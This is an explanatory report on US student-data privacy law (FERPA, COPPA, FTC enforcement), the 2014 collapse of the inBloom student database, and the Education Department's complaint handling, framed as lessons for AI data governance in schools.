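# What the collapse of past education data platforms teaches AI data governance

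## How schools share student data with companies, and which laws apply

Student data is information about an identifiable pupil, including grades, attendance, disciplinary history, health notes and, increasingly, whatever the pupil types, clicks or says into a program. In the United States, school districts share much of it with vendors, the private companies that supply gradebooks, learning apps, cafeteria accounts and bus schedules, and these companies store it on their own computers. Since 2011, several vendors have shut down, had student data stolen or used it for advertising. Each episode tested a safeguard, such as a federal law, a regulator, an industry promise or a contract. Companies that build large general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, now supply schools too, and the earlier vendors' history is the main evidence of which safeguards will work for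 them.

### Why the records leave the school

Schools relied on outsiders long before they used software. *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists bus companies, parent volunteers, yearbook publishers and photographers alongside newer providers such as online assignment tools and emergency alert systems. A district with a few thousand students doesn't have the staff to write and maintain gradebook software, let alone a reading program that adapts to each child, so it licenses both from companies.

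The data a company receives depends on the service it provides. A cafeteria service needs a name and an account balance. A student information system, a district's main database for enrolment, marks and attendance, may hold nearly everything, including grades, disciplinary history and medical information, which the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Chief Privacy Officer’s Processing of Family Educational Rights* (2018) lists as examples of protected material. Software also generates new data about students as they use it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) describes logs of how long a student took over a task, how many attempts the student made and how long the mouse hovered over an item, which might indicate indecision.

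A district uploads a roster of names, classes and perhaps ID numbers to a vendor so that accounts exist on the first day, and pupils then supply more data by using the product. The vendor rarely keeps all of this data in-house. It rents storage from a cloud company, pays another firm to send its email, and may pass a pupil's question to an AI company's model. These firms are subprocessors, meaning companies that receive the data so that the vendor can deliver its service. The district has a contract with the vendor but usually not with the subprocessors, and may not know their names.

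European data-protection law calls the school the controller, because it decides why and how anyone uses the data, and the company a processor, because it may use the data only on the controller's instructions. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. US federal education law lacks these terms. The nearest match is a line in the Department's 2014 guidance, under which a vendor may not share, sell or reuse protected records "except as directed by the school or district".

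### FERPA: the law that binds the school

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) is the federal law on access to school records. Parents may inspect their child's records, ask the school to correct them and, with exceptions, decide who else sees them. A student takes over these rights at 18 or on starting college. The U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* regulations define an "education record" as one that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or "a party acting for" the school. A file therefore remains an education record when it moves to a vendor's server. The definition excludes a teacher's private memory aids and the marks pupils give one another's papers before the teacher collects them.

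By default, a parent must give written consent before a school shares a student's records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Under what conditions is prior consent required to disclose information?* (2023) requires the consent to be signed and dated, and to specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. This is unworkable for a bus contract or a class app, because a child whose parent never returns the app's form cannot join the lesson.

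FERPA's sponsors spoke on the Senate floor of "schools and their agents", but as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the statute does not directly address vendors. In December 2008, a U.S. Department of Education regulation, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), added contractors, consultants, volunteers and other outside parties to the "school officials" with whom a school may share records without asking parents. This school official exception is the usual legal basis for using online services in class. The vendor must do a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees, fit the description of a school official in the school's yearly notice to parents, and be under the school's "direct control" in how it uses and keeps the records. It may use the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them.

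EdSurge's *When Are Edtech Companies 'School Officials'?* (2016) defended the school official exception as sound if schools implement it properly. It compared a school to a hospital, which is responsible to its patients when a contractor loses their files. Privacy advocates sued the Department of Education over a 2011 rule that widened access to student records without consent, as Education Week (2014) reported.

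The exception's weak point is direct control, which a school can establish with very little. The regulations do not require a written agreement, though *Ask the FERPA Professors*, published in January 2026 by the college registrars' association AACRAO, calls a contract the clearest way to prove control. The 2014 guidance accepts a signed contract or, in some cases, terms of service that the school agrees to online, provided those terms restrict what the vendor may do with the data. The law professor Joel Reidenberg told Congress that fewer than 25% of districts' cloud-service agreements specified the purpose of the disclosure and fewer than 7% restricted the sale or marketing of student information, while many let the vendor change the terms without notice. Those figures are more than a decade old, and contracts may well have improved since, but they show that schools were widely using the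 exception under contracts that often lacked the control it requires. Vendors also advertise themselves as "FERPA compliant", a label with no official standing. A presentation by the U.S. Department of Education's privacy office listed an official FERPA seal of approval among things that do not exist.

The eCFR's *What limitations apply to the redisclosure of information?* governs disclosures to subprocessors. Without parental consent, a vendor may pass identifiable records to others only on the school's behalf, and only if the further disclosure would itself qualify under one of FERPA's exceptions. The school must also meet a record-keeping duty. Under these conditions, a vendor can share records with a cloud host that stores files for its service, but not with a data broker that wants a mailing list.

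The rule has a large gap, though, for the data that software companies find most useful. Once a vendor strips all direct and indirect identifiers from its activity logs, FERPA no longer covers them. In one of the Department's examples, a tutoring company collects success rates, time online and keystroke information, removes the identifying details, and uses the rest to develop new products. The Department considers this lawful unless the district's agreement forbids it.

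FERPA applies to schools and education agencies because they take federal education money, and its main sanctions are tied to that money. The Department of Education can withhold funds, end a school's eligibility for funding or order it to stop a practice. It can also investigate a vendor that improperly passes records on. If it finds a violation, the school must deny that vendor access to its records for at least five years, but the vendor pays no fine under FERPA.

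### COPPA and the FTC: the laws that bind the company

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to commercial websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and to general services that know they are collecting data from a child under 13. School employees have no duty to comply with it, according to privacy consultant Linnette Attai in a webinar covered by the trade news site K-12 Dive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote COPPA's detailed rule and enforces it.

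Under COPPA, the company must tell parents what data it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. It must let them review and delete the data, keep it secure, hold it only as long as necessary, and not demand more than an activity reasonably requires. According to the FTC staff's published answers on COPPA, personal information includes a photograph, a recording of a child's voice and a persistent identifier such as the number in a browser cookie. The law covers only information that comes from the child, so it doesn't apply to what an adult types in about a child.

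Schools can consent to data collection on parents' behalf. The notes accompanying the original 1999 rule, quoted in an FTC staff post, let a company presume that a school has obtained parents' consent if the company notifies the school of its practices and the school authorises collection. The school need not have asked the parents. The company may use the data only for the school's benefit and "for no other commercial purpose", and must get the parents' consent for any other use. It also cannot use its terms of service to make teachers responsible for compliance, which the FTC treated as an unfair practice in its case against Edmodo. All this still rests on guidance, since the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) left a proposed school exception out of the binding text.

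A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per COPPA violation, as of January 2025, and state authorities can also bring COPPA cases. For a platform with hundreds of thousands of children, the theoretical total would be absurdly high, but in practice the FTC considers the company's size, the sensitivity of the data and past conduct. In some cases it has sought no penalty.

The FTC can also act under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is older and much broader than COPPA. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and has no age limit, so it protects a sixteen-year-old whom COPPA does not. Deception is the simpler charge. The law firm Willkie's *US Federal Trade Commission Act* gives the example of a company that misstates its privacy practices or security measures in its privacy policy. Unfairness does not require a broken promise, but the FTC has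 to prove more. Under the statute, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its overview of the agency's authority, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A leaked disciplinary file plainly hurts a child, but it is harder to describe that injury in terms a court will accept, and Willkie notes that the FTC has faced significant challenges with such cases.

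The FTC can compel evidence through a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena (FTC, 2025). It can then seek injunctions, restitution and, in some cases, civil penalties. Large fines under Section 5 usually follow a breach of an earlier order, as Facebook's $5 billion penalty did in 2019. Most nonprofit organisations fall outside both Section 5 and COPPA, so neither usually applies when a charity holds student records.

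### A mathematics app for ten-year-olds

Suppose a district signs up for an app that sets arithmetic problems, marks them and offers hints. The district uploads names, classes and teachers from its student information system. These are education records, so the district needs either a signature from every parent or an exception. Setting and marking exercises is work its teachers would otherwise do, so the upload is lawful without parents' signatures if the district's yearly notice counts such vendors as school officials and its contract limits the app to teaching mathematics. If a teacher had instead signed up alone by clicking "agree", the terms of service might have been the only control on how the company used the data. FTC staff advise schools not to leave the decision to individual teachers for roughly this reason.

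When a student under 13 logs in to a company's learning platform, the company collects her data and COPPA applies. The company relies on the school district's authorisation to collect the data, which is valid only if the company has told the district what it collects and will delete the data on request. Her answers, her pace and the hints she asks for go into a progress report. Because the company maintains this report for the school, it is also an education record under FERPA, and if her parents ask to see it, the district must comply within 45 days.

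When a student gets stuck on long division, a math app may send her work to an outside AI model that writes a hint. FERPA permits this if the app company sends the work on the district's behalf and for the same teaching purpose. Under COPPA, the app company must check that the AI company can keep the data secure, monitor its compliance, and set out its expectations in a contract, which the district may never see.

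The company cannot use a student's mistakes to advertise private tutoring to her family. It may use them to improve the app for the district, since the 2014 guidance lets a vendor use identifiable data to improve the service it delivers. Unless the contract says otherwise, it may also strip the names and other identifiers from a year of answers and use them to build a new product. It is harder to say whether the company may train a model on identifiable answers and then sell that model to other districts. Under the wording of the FTC staff's guidance, this looks like a commercial purpose of the company's own, for which a school cannot consent. A vendor would reply that a better model is an improvement to the service the school bought. Much of the argument about AI in schools is about which description is right.

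If an intruder copied the app's database, the FTC could bring a COPPA case over poor security, and also a deception case if the privacy policy had falsely promised encryption. The student's parents could complain to the Department of Education under FERPA, but the department's strongest sanctions fall on the district. No federal agency would have inspected the app before she logged in. If she were thirteen, COPPA would not apply to her.

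### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each safeguard, from the closure of inBloom to the PowerSchool breach, and the answers differ a great deal.

1. Who can start a case? A parent can file a FERPA complaint, but can only report a COPPA violation and hope that the FTC or a state takes it up.
2. What must they show? A false statement in a privacy policy is there to read. Injury from a leak may take years to appear, if anyone can trace it.
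3. What does the company lose? It might be money, customers or access to records, and a bankrupt company may have nothing left to take.
4. Does the remedy reach the data, and what the company built from it? Deleting a database leaves untouched any copy a subprocessor holds and any model the company has already trained.
5. Does the safeguard act before harm or only after? A contract can stop a transfer that has not happened yet. A fine cannot call the records back.

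## inBloom, the shared student database that closed in 2014

inBloom was a nonprofit organisation in Atlanta that offered states and school districts one online store for their student records, along with connections through which companies could build classroom software on top of it. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave it about $100 million. It launched in February 2013 with nine partner states, home to more than 11 million students, and fourteen months later its chief executive announced that it would close. A New York court had ruled in the project's favour, and no regulator had acted against it. Parents brought it down, by way of school boards, state superintendents and finally the New York legislature, so the case is a good test of public opposition as an accountability mechanism.

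### One store in place of many

inBloom set out to solve a real problem. Schools keep attendance in one program, test scores in another and special-education plans in a third, often in formats that don't match. Iwan Streichenberger, inBloom's chief executive, told The Hechinger Report that teachers in one Massachusetts district stored assessments in 20 different places, each with its own login. New York City had already tried to fix this with ARIS, an $80 million database that it developed from 2007 with IBM and the software company Wireless Generation. The city's comptroller audited ARIS in 2012 and found that many teachers were using other systems instead, according to *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), a detailed history of inBloom published by the New York research institute Data & Society.

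Wireless Generation's next idea was a much larger system that combined a data warehouse, banks of lessons and test questions, and a map of the order in which children learn skills. In 2011 the Gates Foundation put $83.3 million into it as the Shared Learning Collaborative, which became inBloom two years later. Federal money also shaped the plan. Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant programme, paid states to build data systems for instruction, among other things. Sharren Bates, who had worked on ARIS and became inBloom's chief product officer, told Bulger and colleagues that she would not have tried to work with states and districts together if that money had not been available.

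A district or state would copy records from its existing systems into inBloom's store, which ran on servers rented from Amazon. The store had more than 400 data fields per student, according to press reports that infoDOCKET (2014) collected, and school officials chose which ones to fill in. inBloom planned to keep each client's records apart, encrypt them, and show each user only what that person's role allowed. The maker of a reading app could build one connection, to inBloom, instead of one for each district's database. Once a district approved the app, the app could draw on that district's records. Education Week (2013) reported that the aim was to spare vendors and districts months of work on duplicate connections. Dashboards would show teachers which children were struggling with which skills. Vicki Phillips of the Gates Foundation had announced the plan in 2011 as a "huge app store"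 for teachers, in a post that did not use the words "data" or "privacy".

Streichenberger insisted that clients were in charge, saying in an interview, "We don't actually control what data is uploaded" (Herold, 2014, *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns*). In European terms, the district or state was the controller, inBloom was the processor, and each app maker was another vendor that the district had let in. inBloom's published commitments barred it and its partners from selling or commercially exploiting the data. Student Privacy Matters' *inBloom Timeline*, a chronology by the project's opponents, reproduces a December 2012 policy that left each district or state to decide whether to tell parents about disclosures to app makers and whether to let parents decline them.

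The service was free at first, but inBloom planned to charge $2 to $5 per student a year from 2015. *Student privacy issue arises with national record database*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, gives this range, which also appears in the Data & Society interviews. *The Logic of Mining Student Data* (LaFave, 2016), a doctoral dissertation on the collapse, gives $5 to $10. At the lower range, all 11 million students in the nine states would have brought in $22 million to $55 million a year, so inBloom needed most of its partners to stay.

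### Why vendors and technology chiefs held back

Companies that sold student information systems usually held and looked after a district's records as part of the service it paid for. Under inBloom's model, the records would sit in a store the vendors didn't run. A technical expert whom Bulger and colleagues quote anonymously summed up the vendors' complaint: inBloom would cut them off from their own systems and then "start trying to charge rent on that". Vendors would also have to rebuild their products to work with a platform that might not last.

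School district technology chiefs worried about losing control of their records. Most were used to keeping them on their own machines or with a vendor they had picked and could replace. James Peterson, the technology chief in Bloomington, Illinois, a pilot district, urged inBloom to let districts run their own copies of the software. He remembered being told, "We're not going to have 50 instances of inBloom around the country," and thinking that there would then probably be none. Illinois later focused on building its own system along the lines he wanted.

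Bates defended the scale, arguing that vendors would join only if they could see the whole thing working. "You can't build half a boat," she said. Streichenberger, who arrived after the main decisions, said he would have been more comfortable starting small. The engineers had also chosen MongoDB, a fairly new kind of database, when the anonymous expert thought they should have used something "known and boring and uninteresting". In that expert's view, inBloom was already failing to win over vendors before the public turned on it, which would mean the parents' campaign brought down a project that was already weak.

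### From nine states to one

Leonie Haimson, who runs a small New York parent group called Class Size Matters, published her first attack on the project in August 2011, six days after Phillips's announcement. Her suspicion began with the contractor, Wireless Generation. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation had bought 90% of the company in 2010 and by the next summer was deep in a scandal over phone hacking at its British newspapers. New York's state comptroller cited the scandal that August when he refused to approve a $27 million contract for Wireless Generation to build a state student database. In December the state's education board agreed instead to share data with the Gates-funded collaborative, whose main software contractor was also Wireless Generation.

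Few people outside New York paid attention until March 4, 2013, when Reuters reported on the database as an education technology conference opened in Texas. An extract in eSchool News' *K-12 student database jazzes tech startups, spooks parents* (2013) describes files on millions of children that included names, addresses, learning disabilities, test scores and sometimes Social Security numbers. Norman Siegel, a civil liberties lawyer helping the protesters, asked what remedies parents would have if the records leaked. Under FERPA, they could only file a complaint with the Department of Education.

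Louisiana was the first state to leave inBloom. *Louisiana Ends Data-Storage Arrangement with inBloom* (Ujifusa, 2013) reported that the state had stored students' details there to check the names, sexes and birth dates on applications to a course-choice programme. Parents and school board members learned from the press about the arrangement and that it involved Social Security numbers. In April 2013 the state superintendent, John White, withdrew the data, a day after he had repeated his support for the arrangement to the state board. Streichenberger called this a "pause" that would help Louisiana move from Social Security numbers to random ones, which is hard to reconcile with inBloom's claim that it had never granted any state a waiver to use Social Security numbers.

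Georgia's superintendent told parents at a town hall on May 4 that he would not share student data with inBloom. By the end of the month, officials in Georgia, Delaware and Kentucky had told Reuters that they had never committed to the project, and Georgia had asked inBloom to remove it from the list of partners. An inBloom spokesman conceded that the list had been "confusing". Part of the apparent loss of support was therefore a correction, because inBloom had announced nine partners when several were only interested. The Council of Chief State School Officers, which represents state superintendents and was an early backer, had also become less supportive. It now favoured only a planned library of lesson plans that needed no student data.

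Guilford County, the only pilot district in North Carolina, dropped out on August 1 without giving reasons. Losing Jefferson County, Colorado, was a bigger setback because its officials had been the most enthusiastic in the country. In September its superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, promised parents that they could opt out. In November, after a bitter campaign that was also about a statewide tax increase, voters elected a new board majority that opposed inBloom. The board ended the pilot the same week. Stevenson told Education Week (2014) that the critics had not been a majority of parents. Chicago declined to take part later that month, and Illinois let its other districts choose. By the end of 2013 New York was, in practice, the last customer.

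### The last stand in New York

New York had built much more around inBloom than the other states had. It planned to upload records for nearly all of its 2.6 million students, and its contracts required dashboard companies to work with the database. Schools that took Race to the Top money had to use the state's data portal, which had inBloom at its core. In late October 2013, districts began returning the federal money to avoid the dashboards, and about forty had done so by February 2014, but state officials told them that their students' data would go to inBloom anyway. David Gamberg, the superintendent in Southold on Long Island, asked inBloom to delete his district's records and quoted the clause in the state's agreement that allowed it. He got no answer, according to Haimson (2016), whose history draws on emails she obtained from the state under its freedom of information law.

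In November, twelve New York City parents sued the state education department under New York's Personal Privacy Protection Law, which limits what state agencies may disclose about people. They asked the court to cancel the agreement, order the destruction of any data already transferred and forbid disclosure without parental consent (Herold, 2014, *Judge Dismisses New York Parents' Lawsuit Against inBloom*).

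Justice Thomas Breslin dismissed the case in February 2014. The law allows an agency to pass personal data to a contractor without consent if its official duties require it. Breslin reasoned that the department had hired a vendor to build the portal to carry out its duties, which include supervising schools and furthering education. He accepted a sworn statement that the new system could support more security protections than local districts were using. He also found, according to EdSurge (2014), that state law controlled the department's release of data more tightly than it controlled the districts'.

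Haimson answered in *Justice denied!* (2014), a post on her blog NYC Public School Parents, that the reasoning was circular. If an agency can show that a disclosure is necessary by stating that it serves the agency's duties, the word "necessary" rules nothing out. She pointed out that no other state was sending its data to inBloom, and that on the department's own timetable the dashboards might run for four months at most before the funding ended. Her objection is strong, but Breslin asked only whether the state had a reasonable basis for its decision. A judge applying that low bar can uphold a plan he thinks foolish. The suit did have one effect. Haimson wrote that the department had not filed a privacy impact statement, which the law requires, in more than thirty years, and that it filed one a month after the parents sued.

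In December 2013, fifty Democrats in the New York Assembly asked the state education commissioner, John King, to withhold student data from inBloom. In March 2014 the Assembly voted 117 to 10 to let parents opt out of data sharing with vendors, and on March 31 the legislature approved a state budget that included a ban. The provision, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Release of student information to certain entities*, forbids the state education department to give student information to any organisation that stores it in order to feed dashboards, and requires the department to have such data deleted. The ban also covers records stripped of identifying details, which FERPA does not cover. It does not apply to regional public bodies that provide the same service, and it does not stop a district from hiring a company of its choice. It is therefore narrower than the bar on hiring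 outside companies to store student data that Herold described.

The department told inBloom to delete what it held. On April 21 Streichenberger announced the closure and blamed "generalized public concerns about data misuse".

### Was the database unsafe?

Neither Haimson's history, which is sharply critical of inBloom, nor the Data & Society study records a breach, sale or unauthorised use of the data. White said no vendor had received Louisiana's records. New York's dashboards, the largest planned use of the data, never launched.

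It is harder to establish what data inBloom held. A New York City official told a town hall in April 2013 that much confidential student data was already stored there. In September, Ken Wagner, a state deputy commissioner, testified under oath that the state had uploaded no data that identified students. In November, King told the Assembly that the state had uploaded a large amount of student data without names to help inBloom test the system. These statements may be compatible, since the city and the state could have uploaded data separately, but legislators and parents had no way to check. Haimson records the state's order to delete the data but no outside confirmation that inBloom complied.

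People who had examined inBloom's security mostly praised it. Greg Mortimer, the technology chief in Jefferson County, said that an independent review had validated it and that inBloom could protect the data better than any single district. inBloom was usually compared with ordinary school computers, which were a low standard. Bill Fitzgerald, a former educator who followed the project, noted on FunnyMonkey that schools and colleges had reported more than 725 data breaches between April 2005 and March 2014. Critics emphasized a line in inBloom's privacy policy that it could not "guarantee the security of the information stored". Madda (2014) observed in *Where inBloom Wilted* that many software companies print similar statements.

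Emails Haimson obtained show that on April 21, 2013, more than a year after New York committed to the project, King asked the Gates Foundation whether it could quickly find four or five leading independent privacy experts to endorse inBloom's approach. He received one statement from a lawyer on inBloom's payroll and another from a consultant the foundation was paying, who had been reviewing the security documents for four weeks. Wagner replied that the state needed statements from people "not paid by inBloom", but Haimson writes that none came.

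On this evidence, inBloom was probably no less secure than the systems it would have replaced, but the state signed up before it had independent grounds for thinking so. One intrusion into a central store could also expose records from several states. According to Student Privacy Matters, the foundation's contract with New York shielded the foundation from nearly all liability for a breach. Siegel's question about remedies was therefore fair even if the encryption was excellent.

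### Was it badly explained?

Bulger and colleagues blamed inBloom's failure mainly on poor explanation of the project. Between October 2015 and December 2016 they interviewed 18 people who had been involved, for one to two hours each, working from the same list of 12 questions. They found many of them by snowball sampling, which meant starting with people they knew of and asking each one whom to speak to next. This method suits a small group of insiders, but it tends to miss people outside the first interviewees' circle. Three of the 18 had held senior jobs at inBloom. Haimson is the only campaigner against inBloom on the published list, though the list also includes Mary Fox Alter, a New York superintendent whose district had returned its federal money.

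They concluded that inBloom failed because the public had little tolerance for risk and uncertainty, and because inBloom did not show what it was good for or win people over. "Trust" was one of the words interviewees used most. Tom Dunn, the communications director at New York's education department, said he kept asking for examples of what the system would do for a particular teacher or principal, and never got enough. Jeff Alderson, the technical architect for New York's version, recalled inBloom giving technical answers to parents' emotional questions. Another participant remembered its staff arriving at school meetings in black suits and sitting at the back with their laptops. Fitzgerald told Madda that the launch had been aimed almost entirely at vendors rather than schools, which fed the belief that inBloom's purpose was to hand student data to corporations.

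This explanation is believable but incomplete. The people behind inBloom had plenty of communications help and communicated a great deal, but mostly with one another and with reporters. Haimson's emails show the foundation's public relations firm supplying talking points, and state officials and consultants planning how to answer her letters and press conferences. The same officials declined to meet her group, refused to answer the 16 written questions it submitted, and sat through a town hall in Brooklyn without speaking.

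Jefferson County comes closest to testing whether a better explanation could have saved inBloom. It tried hardest to explain the project. It trained teachers, made videos that Peterson was still using years later, and had union officers speak to the board in inBloom's favour. The district still dropped the project. One district is weak evidence, and the tax vote makes the result harder to interpret.

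Bulger and colleagues disclose that Data & Society received money from Microsoft and, in the past, from the Gates Foundation, but that no funder had a role in the research. They also disclose that McCormick had worked for a company with a $31 million contract on New York's data portal. Two of the interviewees also reviewed the study. The education blog Curmudgucation (2017) drew attention to the funding. These connections don't make the interviews false, but they may have some bearing on why the researchers wrote at length about how inBloom should have talked to parents, and quoted comparisons of its opponents to anti-vaccination campaigners, but spent little time on whether parents should have had a veto.

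### Could anyone refuse?

Haimson objected chiefly to the lack of parental consent. "There was no consideration of having parental input or parental consent," she told Madda. The record supports her. In October 2012 a lawyer for New York's education department wrote that parents had no right to consent, because the purpose of the sharing was to improve instruction. Two days later Stacey Childress, who led the project at the Gates Foundation, wrote that federal law required districts to honour opt-out requests. The foundation abandoned that position in December. In March 2013 Haimson and others asked Michele Cahill of the Carnegie Corporation, who was leading inBloom's governance planning, to reserve at least one board seat for a parent, and Cahill rejected the idea. Hundreds of parents sent opt-out letters that spring. King eventually replied to about 800 people with a letter that, Haimson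 notes, never named inBloom.

The department had a sound legal argument in FERPA's school official exception, and Breslin read the state privacy law as allowing much the same thing. inBloom could truthfully refer any parent who complained to the district or the state, and the New York authorities told parents that no consent was needed. Districts could decline the dashboards but not the data upload, which only the people who had signed the agreement could refuse.

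This explains why New York's argument grew so fierce and moved to the legislature. In a December 2013 survey by the state's School Boards Association, 75% of board members opposed sending personal student data to inBloom, and 78% thought parents should be able to opt out. The following March, the Assembly voted by a wide margin for an opt-out. Had the department offered one in 2012, perhaps only a few thousand families would have used it, and the department might well have kept most of the data.

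There are two reasons to doubt that a lack of consent fully explains inBloom's collapse. Jefferson County offered parents an opt-out and the project still failed there, although the offer came after months of protest. Parents also had no more say over the companies that already held their children's records, yet those companies drew far less protest.

### Why other companies escaped

On the day inBloom announced its closure, PowerSchool, a student information system then owned by the publisher Pearson, held records on roughly 13 million American schoolchildren, according to Herold. That is more students than inBloom's nine states had between them. LaFave asks why, if outside pressure forced inBloom to close, so many other firms that managed student data carried on, and in some cases grew. He answers that inBloom's managers applied market thinking to something that people regard as belonging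 to a community. But the same could be said of its competitors, so part of the difference must be that inBloom was easier to attack.

inBloom was a single, named project with a few partners, each with a superintendent, school board or governor sensitive to public criticism. Its backers were famous, and many people distrusted them. Conservatives and libertarians who worried about government databases joined liberals who disliked corporate influence on schools in opposing it, and both sides could link it to the Common Core, the national curriculum standards then under attack from left and right. inBloom also published its privacy policy and its list of unfinished software tasks, and its dealings with state officials were subject to freedom of information requests. Because it depended on scale, losing one very large state was enough to end it.

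A company that sells to districts one at a time gives opponents no such single target. Each contract is a routine purchase by a local office, and a parent who gets one cancelled does not affect the contracts in neighboring districts. Some vendors also learned to avoid storing student data centrally. Tyler Bosmeny, the chief executive of Clever, a start-up that passes student data between schools and learning apps, told Education Week (2014) that his company would "never build data warehouses". New York's law still allowed companies to sell directly to districts. Fitzgerald predicted at the time that the state's exit would open the way for Pearson, Clever and others to make such sales to districts, many of which failed to write adequate contracts.

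Bulger and colleagues found that by 2017 schools were adopting closed, proprietary products piecemeal, and that these lacked the transparency inBloom's opponents had asked for. Bulger said in Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) that most platforms then in use would fail the checklist critics had applied to inBloom. An executive who studied the case could reasonably have concluded that publishing less was safer.

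Public opposition held inBloom accountable in ways that no law of the time could. Anyone could start it, nobody had to prove an injury, and it stopped New York's transfer of named records before it happened. It also led to the organisation's closure, though the people in charge did not suffer the same fate, and King went on to become acting US secretary of education. But the campaign took Haimson's side nearly three years, and opposition works only on what the public can see. It is also not a reliable way to distinguish careful systems from careless ones, so parents may have closed a database with better controls than the systems where their children's records stayed.

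The campaign's wider effects included an industry pledge later in 2014 and a wave of state laws. Haimson and Rachael Stickland, a parent from Colorado, founded the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy in July 2014. In June 2026 Haimson's group Class Size Matters was still contesting New York City's handling of student data, including its policies on artificial intelligence. In its *Testimony on DOE's shoddy privacy & AI policies* (2026), the group complained that none of the school officials who testified at a City Council hearing would say when the city's revised AI guidelines would appear.

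## How the US Department of Education enforced FERPA

If inBloom had leaked children's records, their parents' only recourse under FERPA would have been a complaint to the Department of Education. One small office, the Student Privacy Policy Office, receives all such complaints. It was called the Family Policy Compliance Office until the Department merged it with a sister unit that gave advice. The office has the legal power to end a school district's federal funding, but until recently it mostly sent letters, often years after the complaint. Since 2025 it has acted much faster, but almost entirely in disputes over what schools tell the parents of transgender students, and hardly at all in cases about vendors.

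### From complaint to sanction

Only a parent, or a student who is over 18 or in college, may file a complaint. It must be in writing, allege specific facts, and arrive within 180 days of the violation or of the day the family knew or should have known about it.

These conditions suit disputes over transcripts but work badly for misconduct by a vendor. If the company behind the ten-year-old's arithmetic app passed her answers to a data broker, her parents would have to find out, realise that FERPA covers the transfer, and describe it in some detail. In a 2018 audit of the office, the Department's Inspector General pointed out that families may never complain about a school's dealings with a vendor because they don't know about them. The office can open a case without a complaint, an authority that the Department spelled out in its rules in 2008, but it first did so in 2018.

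If a complaint meets the conditions, the office writes to the family and the school, and the school replies in writing, usually enclosing its FERPA policies. The office then sends both sides its findings. If it finds a violation, it lists the steps the school must take and gives the school a period to take them voluntarily. In correspondence from its files, the U.S. Department of Education (2015) said it aimed to "work cooperatively with schools and districts to achieve their voluntary compliance", and gave staff training and a memorandum explaining the rules as examples of remedies.

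The Department can cut off the school's funding or seek an order against it only if the school misses that deadline, under eCFR's *How does the Secretary enforce decisions?*.

The office has fewer powers over a vendor. It can demand reports and policies from one, under a rule that CustomsMobile republishes. If a vendor has improperly passed records on, the office must tell it how to comply and give it reasonable time to do so, according to the rule in FindLaw's *What are the responsibilities of the Office in the enforcement process?*. A five-year ban on sharing records with the vendor may follow, but it binds only the school that supplied them, so a company with 500 client districts could keep serving 499.

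### Why families cannot sue

In the 1990s, an employee of Gonzaga University told Washington State's teacher-licensing agency about an allegation of sexual misconduct against a student who was training to be a teacher. The student sued, and a jury awarded him damages, including some for the release of his records in breach of FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected the FERPA claim by seven votes to two.

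The majority reasoned that a law attaching conditions to federal money gives individuals a right to sue only if Congress says so unmistakably. FERPA's main privacy provision forbids federal funding for any school with a "policy or practice" of releasing records improperly. The majority read this as an instruction to the Department about schools' general conduct that gave individual students no rights. Congress had also set up an office to hear complaints, which the majority took as a further sign that it did not intend families to sue. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the statute refers repeatedly to the rights of parents and students.

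The complaints office was a weak substitute for a court even then. The Department's chief privacy officer later told the auditors she had seen letters from the 1990s apologising for delays of three to four years.

Families can still sue if their state has another law that applies, and a state attorney general may act for them. The federal government can also sue to enforce FERPA itself. Cole (2021), in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a legal review for Congress, cites *United States v. Miami University*, in which a federal appeals court, also in 2002, upheld an order stopping an Ohio university from releasing student records. A court can therefore make a school obey FERPA without any cut to its funding, but only if the government asks it to.

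### The Agora complaint, 2012 to 2017

Agora Cyber Charter School was a publicly funded online school in Pennsylvania that taught through other companies' platforms, mainly K12 Inc.'s. To enrol a child, a parent had to accept K12's terms of use. These let the company and its affiliates and licensees use, modify and distribute registration data and what a child posted on parts of the site "in any form, anywhere and for any purpose". According to *FERPA Ruling Provides Privacy Advocates and Educators with Clearer Interpretation of Rights* (Abamu, 2018), a parent complained on December 16, 2012. The Department issued its finding almost five years later, in November 2017.

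Agora argued that it had not forced parents to accept K12's terms, since they could choose another school. The Department disagreed, because a school cannot require parents to give up their FERPA rights as a condition of enrolment. K12's terms would have let the company share a child's information even with future employers.

The parent also said that Agora lacked the "direct control" over K12 that the school official exception requires. The Department found no violation on this point, because in 2012 it had not yet published guidance on how a school could establish that control. This was generous to Agora, since the requirement had been in the rules for nearly four years when the parent complained. In *New US Dept of Ed Finding*, a commentary for the Future of Privacy Forum, the lawyers Barrett and Vance read the letter as a warning that the Department would hold schools to a higher standard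 from then on.

They also called it the first finding letter to fault an education technology company's policies directly. The violation was still Agora's, even though K12 had written the terms, and FERPA provided no way to fine K12. The Inspector General's auditors described what is evidently the same case, in which an online charter school with more than 8,000 students required all of them to waive their FERPA rights. They warned that a school with an unlawful policy may keep applying it to new students for years while a complaint is pending.

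### What the auditors found in 2018

To find out whether the office handled complaints promptly and effectively, the auditors examined 74 of them: all 24 investigations that the office had closed in the year to September 2017, 20 that were still open, 20 it had set aside as inactive and 10 it had dismissed. They read the letters on each, interviewed staff and sat in on the meetings where staff sorted new complaints. They did not judge whether the office had interpreted FERPA correctly.

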